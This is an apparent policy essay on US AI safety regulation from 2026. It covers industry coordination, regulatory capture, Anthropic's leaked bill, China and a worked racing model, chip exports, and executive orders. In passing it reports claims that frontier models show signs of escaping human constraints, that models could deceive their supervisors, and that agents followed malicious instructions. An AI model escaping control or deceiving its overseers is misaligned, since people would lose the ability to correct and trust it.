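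Sacks told the companies to go ahead, but without the antitrust waiver that he said would let them form a cartel. Constantin reports that Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. Bolt (2026) concluded in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that they didn't need Washington's permission.

Any one company can slow down without permission, but it may lose out to rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs would each earn $8 billion if both slowed down and $5 billion if both raced, because racing leads to costly accidents. If only one raced, it would earn $10 billion and the other $2 billion. Each lab therefore earns more by racing, whether the other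 slows down ($10 billion instead of $8 billion) or races ($5 billion instead of $2 billion). As a result, both race and earn less than if both had slowed down, even if both wanted to slow down.

They could escape by making an enforced agreement, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. Sacks skipped over this when he advised the companies simply to "agree". Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

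Sacks has a point about cartels, which face the same dilemma. Oil producers who agree to pump less can each profit by secretly pumping more. So companies' need for an enforced agreement doesn't show that the agreement serves the public. That depends on what they agree to restrain. A promise to finish safety tests before training a stronger model could protect outsiders, while a promise not to undercut one another's prices would only protect the companies. A legislature could write an exemption that allowed the first kind of promise, forbade the second, and required an official to attend the companies' meetings, but executives could still collude in private.

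Some people who share Sacks's suspicion, including Karpf (2026), want the government to restrain the industry rather than leave it alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he objected to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, since bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

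### Too broad and too weak

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics on opposing sides attacked the draft.

Sacks objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 training operations. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he argued that the leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold, and that large labs can absorb compliance costs more easily than the smaller firms the bill might reach, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

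A rough calculation supports him. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Compliance costs of $5 million would add more than a third to that. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, at about $1.4 billion, the same $5 million would add less than half a percent. A revenue test like California's would protect the startup, so an opponent who worries mainly about startups should ask for one before asking Congress to drop the bill.

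Safety advocates thought the draft was far too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, before blocking a model, the government would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and fell within a definition of catastrophe that closely follows California's. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

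Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without any license or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the possible harm to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would also override state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department strengthen the federal rules later. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

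The bootleggers Andreessen describes want burdensome rules that small rivals can't meet. Safety advocates more often fear that companies will capture regulation to make it ineffective. For "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The interviews show what experts fear rather than how often it happens, but they give reason to doubt that a captured rule must be strict.

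Anthropic's draft could fit either theory, or both, since a law could cover many firms and still require little of the largest. Hashim offers a simpler explanation, which is that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection from a capricious government. That would be self-interest, but not an attempt to crush startups. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

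### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with a tougher outline for legislation. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that under the proposal a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might gain the power to block training or releases.

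That power partly answers the safety advocates who had attacked the October draft, but it did not satisfy Sacks, who called the plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day.

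The waiting period is an odd way to protect a market leader. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leader had to wait, its rivals could close up to half of that gap in 60 days, or three-quarters in 90. If everyone had to wait, the gap would probably change less, and the leader's position would be more secure. Whether the rule helps Anthropic therefore depends heavily on which companies it covers and when each company's wait begins. An approval process is more worrying, because a company with experienced lawyers and a long record with the regulator would usually get through it faster.

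### The open-weight objection

Developers of open-weight models object that they can't control a model once people have downloaded it, and a revenue exemption doesn't solve that problem. Meta could easily pay $5 million, but it can't shut down downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safety filters. A rule that requires developers to keep control of a model after release may therefore amount to a ban on publishing it.

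Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit from restrictions on open models, because free models push down their prices. Universities, small businesses and foreign developers who build on open models would lose. In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed. In its own position, published three days later, the company warned that models could help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers use one company's model to train another. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want that, since distillation copies what it sells. It also has a security argument, and outsiders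 can't easily tell which matters more to it.

Not every rule that burdens open models is a product of regulatory capture. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so regulators have good reason to ask for more evidence before an open release than before a closed one. A fair rule would depend on how much danger publication adds to what people can already do with existing models and a search engine. If it adds very little, a restriction mostly protects closed competitors. If the model would make it much easier to build a biological weapon, the developer's inability to control copies is the reason for the rule. Disclosure laws such as California's are much less of a problem for open models, since a company can publish a safety plan whether or not it publishes its weights.

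### How to tell capture from sincere support

A rule's details are better evidence of whom it favours than its supporters' speeches. In 1977 Congress effectively required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, traced this requirement to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, who feared losing customers to western mines with cleaner coal. Legislators can look for a similar clause in an AI bill, one that helps a large company without making anyone safer, and offer to remove it. A company that mainly wants safety should accept an exemption for small developers or a higher compute threshold, provided that dangerous models remain covered.

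A company's willingness to accept burdens is also informative. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the company has begun working with some. That is better evidence than endorsing a future law, though embedded evaluators also help Anthropic sell to customers who care about safety. Lobbying records show that most of the largest technology companies have at some point opposed state safety bills, directly or through trade groups, which is hard to explain if such bills mainly benefit them. These companies may still welcome a federal law they had helped to write, so investigators should compare what a company says in public with the text it gives to legislators. The leak made that comparison possible for Anthropic, whose private draft was weaker than many of its supporters had expected.

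Critics also point to financial ties. Sacks says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, and Erickson notes that some of Anthropic's owners also fund groups campaigning for regulation. Two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are major donors to AI safety work. Both were funding it before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so they didn't start because of their investment. But the investment now gives them a financial interest, which Congress could address by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and by funding some evaluators itself. Opponents of regulation who invest in AI startups deserve the same scrutiny.

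The most direct evidence would come from the market after a law takes effect. If safety rules protect incumbents, fewer new developers should appear, investors should avoid firms approaching the revenue threshold, and the largest companies should gain customers from companies just above the threshold. But California's law has applied only since January 2026. Peukert and colleagues could detect Google's gain from the GDPR within months because they had many websites to compare. Researchers studying frontier AI will have only a few dozen companies, in a market that would be changing quickly even without the law.

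## Would stricter rules let China take the lead?

A safety rule that treats every American company fairly could still put them all at a disadvantage to their Chinese competitors. President Trump raised this fear in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and federal legislation. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him as alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and adding, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

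The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
2. Safety rules slow American developers.
3. Chinese developers will not slow down.
4. American safety rules therefore shift power to China.

Even if all three premises are true, a rule that delays American companies by two weeks is very different from one that delays them by two years. Some people would accept that stricter rules would let China take the lead and still want the rules. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of voters wanted to slow AI down to make it safe even if China got ahead, though the question made slowing down sound attractive by promising safety in return.

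### Does the leading country win?

The best reason to think stricter rules would let China take the lead is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests how a lead of a few months could grow. A country with much better models might also find the weaknesses in its rivals' computer networks first.

There are some historical reasons to doubt that developing AI first would be decisive. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and it did not use those years to settle the rivalry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic power mainly by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, not by inventing it first. If he is right, a law that discourages thousands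 of hospitals and factories from using AI could harm American power more than a law covering a dozen developers.

People who expect a small lead to become decisive must believe that AI could soon transform the balance of power within months. A technology that powerful would also be very dangerous to its own developer if it escaped control, so it is harder for them to argue that AI is too ordinary to need testing. Ding's view makes both the race and the catastrophe less urgent.

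### How much of the lead would a delay use up?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is similar. Erickson's figure of four months is for the best open models, which are mostly Chinese. The table compares these figures with Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

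| Source of estimate | American lead | Share used by 60 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson | 4 months | 50% | 75% |
| Epoch AI | 7 months | 29% | 43% |
| Sacks | 6–9 months | 22–33% | 33–50% |

A single wait would therefore leave the United States ahead on every estimate, but repeated waits add up. Suppose American companies produce a new generation of models every six months and stop work completely for 60 days each time. Each generation would then take eight months, and after two years the companies would be six months behind where they would otherwise have been, losing nearly all of a seven-month lead. With 90-day waits they would lose eight months, and China would be ahead.

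These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Amodei's proposal would not stop all work during the wait, and Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and research. The published gaps also compare released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. But opponents are right that lawmakers should consider how a recurring delay would add up over several generations of models, not just one.

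None of this applies to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which don't make companies wait. Some safety duties could even protect the American lead. In a spring 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that security researchers used Claude in September to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. Copying a stolen model can quickly erase a seven-month lead, so a rule requiring better security might protect more of that lead than companies would lose by complying.

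Chips and electricity probably matter more than paperwork requirements. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". China's models are only months behind, which suggests that its developers have closed much of the gap through efficient methods, rented or smuggled American chips, and copying. China leads in energy, generating more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024 and adding roughly eight times as much new capacity. A local ban on data centers could therefore affect the race more than a duty to publish a safety plan, though Trump attacked opposition to AI and to data centers together.

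### Racing to the precipice

Supporters of regulation also worry about a race with China, but they fear that both countries will skip safety work to win it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, and 1, which makes disaster impossible. Safety work takes time, so a team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.

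A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team and a Chinese team know each other's skill, and the American team is 0.3 ahead. If enmity is 1, the Chinese team loses nothing by dropping every precaution, because it regards defeat and disaster as equally bad. The highest safety level the American team can then choose and still stay in front is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the American lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

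Less hostility makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the American team can raise its safety to 0.6. The Chinese team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. But if it lets the American team win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. That is at least as good, so it has no reason to reduce its safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

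More teams can raise the risk because the two best are likely to be closer together. If skill is spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from about 67% to 83%. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill, because a team that knows it is behind knows it can win only by taking risks.

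The same model can represent a safety rule. The example below keeps the American lead at 0.3 and enmity at 1, and adds a law that requires a safety level of at least 0.5.

| Who must meet the minimum? | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | United States | 0.3 | 70% |
| American team only | China | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| Both teams | United States | 0.8 | 20% |

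The second row shows the opponents' strongest case. An American rule that sets the American team back by more than its lead lets China win and makes the world less safe. The third row shows why supporters want an agreement with China. If the Chinese team can't go below 0.5, the American team can use its whole lead for extra safety.

A rule that covers only American companies can still help if they are racing mainly against each other. Suppose a second American company is only 0.05 behind the first, while the Chinese team remains 0.3 behind. Without a rule, the leader can raise its safety level to only 0.05 before the second company catches up, and the chance of disaster is 95%. If both American companies must meet a minimum of 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.3 and still match the Chinese team's speed. The chance of disaster falls to 70%, and the United States doesn't give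 up its lead. This three-team race seems closer to the real situation than a contest between two teams, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors.

Opponents of regulation reject several of the model's assumptions. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely would deny that a careless winner destroys everything, and would see safety delays as mostly wasted time. LeCun would question the trade-off between safety and speed, since he regards making a machine safe as part of making it work. A company whose agents attack other people's websites may also lose time cleaning up, as OpenAI did. And coming second is not a disaster if several countries can share the benefits of AI.

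Diplomats instead complain that the teams in the model can't negotiate or check what the others are doing. Governments can do both, although checking is difficult.

### What China requires of its developers

Chinese developers already need the government's clearance before they can offer a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules that took effect in August 2023 also require companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they launch a generative AI service to the public. The regulator had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content with both visible marks and hidden data in the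 file.

Much of China's AI regulation is political censorship. The 2023 rules require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens the state. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks to check for, starting with political ones, then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions, and their model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate forbidden list. A model could fail for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre honestly, but might pass even if it was good at hacking.

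China's censorship rules take up its developers' time, so American companies would not be the only ones facing regulation. But the rules do little to prevent a catastrophe. They also exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered a private research model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to catastrophic risk. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly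 improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

However, an essay does not commit Beijing to passing an AI law. The cabinet included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Beijing also softened its generative AI rules between the first draft and the final version, after companies and scholars objected that nobody could guarantee truthful output.

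Enforcement in China depends heavily on what the leadership wants at the time. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. In 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. The Chinese government is clearly willing to hold back its technology companies when it sees a threat to its own control. It is much less certain that it would do so to prevent an AI catastrophe, because there is no well-known case in which it has had to make that choice.

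### Chip exports as a test of consistency

Anyone who opposes safety rules because they would help China should be at least as worried about selling China the chips it needs to catch up. The Trump administration opposed many safety rules, citing competition, yet it let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far better than the chips the company could previously sell there.

The administration defends selling chips to China by arguing that Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, which leaves Chinese chipmakers with less money to improve them. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) agree that more American restrictions would push their companies toward self-sufficiency. But the sales have so far been a weak test of this argument. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply.

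The administration moved in the other direction on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Suppliers will need a license for any data center in the world that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of computing power, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That limit is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

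The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the administration put good relations with China ahead of keeping its lead, and the officials responsible can hardly object in principle to giving up a smaller part of that lead for safety.

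Congress has been more consistent on chips. The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Tang describes Senate proposals to track chips, review export licenses and make allies match American restrictions. Some supporters of safety rules, including Amodei, also want strict chip controls. Their position makes sense in the racing model because a larger lead gives American developers more room for safety, but the lead makes the world safer only if developers use it for safety.

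Chip controls can also reduce safety. If Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to keep their country down, enmity rises, and the leading team's safety level falls unless its lead grows by at least the same proportion. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leading team a safety level of 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 but the enmity to 0.8, its safety level falls to 0.5.

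### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China agreed to new AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

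Trump and Xi Jinping approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents when Xi visited Washington later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or how the other side should respond to an alert. Without an agreed definition of a reportable incident, one country could mistake the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

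The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention that agreement, but reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

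These talks give some reason to think China might accept some joint restraint, but they haven't yet committed either country to slowing anything down. Bessent included pre-release safety checks for advanced models in the American side's expected agenda, but China's public summary left them out. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

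In an article that Hashim and colleagues summarize, Julian Gewirtz argues that the United States will have to fix AI governance at home to persuade China to cooperate. American negotiators can't credibly offer tests of American companies in exchange for tests in China if no American law lets the government require testing. Opponents could answer that Congress should pass such a law only once China has agreed to match it. A statute could build in that condition by delaying its most burdensome duties, such as a recurring 90-day wait, until the president certifies that China has adopted similar ones. Duties that cause little delay, such as reporting incidents and guarding models against theft, would not need that condition.

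## How has White House policy changed since 2023?

No federal statute requires AI developers to test their models. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that required the largest developers to report on the tests they ran. Donald Trump ended that requirement by executive order nearly 15 months later, on his first day back in office. Executive orders direct federal agencies in using powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides. They need no vote in Congress, so the next president can cancel them alone. By December 2026 Trump's officials were asking AI companies for early access to new models, incident reports and outside audits, but they made none of it compulsory.

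### Biden's reporting requirement

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered civil rights, jobs, privacy and much else. Its main safety rule required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. For example, a model might help amateurs make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or deceive the people supervising it.

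The reporting duty in President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A covered company had to describe its current and planned training, explain how it protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

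Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law best known for letting presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and anyone who refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Republicans in Congress and free-market groups objected that the Act was meant to help the country produce what it needed for defense, and that the country had no shortage of AI models. They accused Biden of using an emergency law to do what Congress had not agreed to. Some also feared that a president might later use the Act to control what companies built.

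Supporters replied that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that the Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey industries. That is a reasonable defense of a request for information, but in September 2024 the department proposed a permanent duty to report every quarter, which goes well beyond an occasional survey. The department never finished that rule, and no court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

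There was little time to see what the order could do before it was revoked. Grok-3, the first released model above the order's main threshold, came out a month later, although the duty to report planned training would have applied to such models earlier.

### What Trump repealed and what he kept

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it was one of 78 Biden actions he canceled. Trump used the document's opening section to attack diversity programs and open borders. Biden had also invoked emergency economic powers for planned rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump therefore notified Congress of the revocation under the emergency-powers laws, in a letter printed as the White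 House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, but it didn't automatically undo everything agencies had already done. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that hindered American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, but could keep the rest. In April 2025, the budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but still required agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses.

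The federal testing center also survived, under a new name. Biden's administration had set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. So federal staff were testing models before release, with the companies' consent, well before Trump's June 2026 order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

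CAISI continued to test American models. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The center also began publishing comparisons with Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Such findings served both safety and the administration's aim of beating China.

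Executive Order 14179 led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contained more than 90 recommendations. Most aimed to speed up AI, for instance through faster permits for data centers, support for open-weight models and exports of American technology. The plan also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. But it called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work and how to control them. It also continued a policy from Biden's order of screening purchases of synthetic DNA, to make it harder to order the ingredients of a biological weapon.

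CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes White House policy as shifting from governing AI's risks under Biden to winning the race with China under Trump. That fits compulsory rules, but the government kept much of its expertise in testing. Officials still fought disclosure laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a fairly light transparency bill from a Utah Republican, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

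### The review order of June 2026

In May 2026 Trump nearly signed an order on reviewing AI models before release. He postponed the signing on May 21, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Mitchell describes the version he signed on June 2 as scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical" to it, so it is unclear whether the callers achieved much more than a delay.

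The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review process has four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
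3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that organizations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defenses early.

Trump cited only his general authority as president and named no statute that compels companies to take part. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A company that refuses a review breaks no law, and the order gives officials no power to block the company's model.

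| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Authority | Defense Production Act | General presidential authority |
| Models covered | Mainly those above 10^26 operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Information, including the developer's own test results | Access to the model itself |
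| Power to block a release | None | None |

Biden's reporting duty had more legal force and covered more kinds of danger. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because officials with access to a model can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's results.

Unlike a compute threshold, a classified threshold measures a dangerous ability directly, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on it or to hide what the model can do. But a developer can't work out in advance whether a classified threshold covers it, as it could by counting training operations under a compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether officials were treating a favored company more gently than its rivals.

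The administration kept the framework for these voluntary reviews secret too. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its August 1 deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Officials discussed the framework with technology companies on August 4. More than five weeks later, they still hadn't published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

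After the August meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. This would spare small developers a review that could delay them, but it would also let models skip review even though nobody can recall them after publication. The exemption makes sense only if cheaper open models can't do much damage, which becomes less certain as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power.

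Under the June order, a developer can decline to take part in the voluntary reviews, whereas a Senate bill would make it illegal to release a model without approval. Some observers nevertheless think the reviews already work like a licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. That may be a fair description of how the leading companies behave, since they have good reason to please a government that buys their products and controls their exports.

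### From "hoax" to a task force

Trump's language became more hostile in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Vice President JD Vance sounded more worried but also rejected the companies' request for regulation. Hashim and colleagues quote him as telling the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

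On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He has called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

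The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two main pieces of work. The first is a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biological threats and "model control and accountability". Those advisers include Sacks, Andreessen and Zuckerberg, so people who have argued against many safety rules may help judge how serious the risks are.

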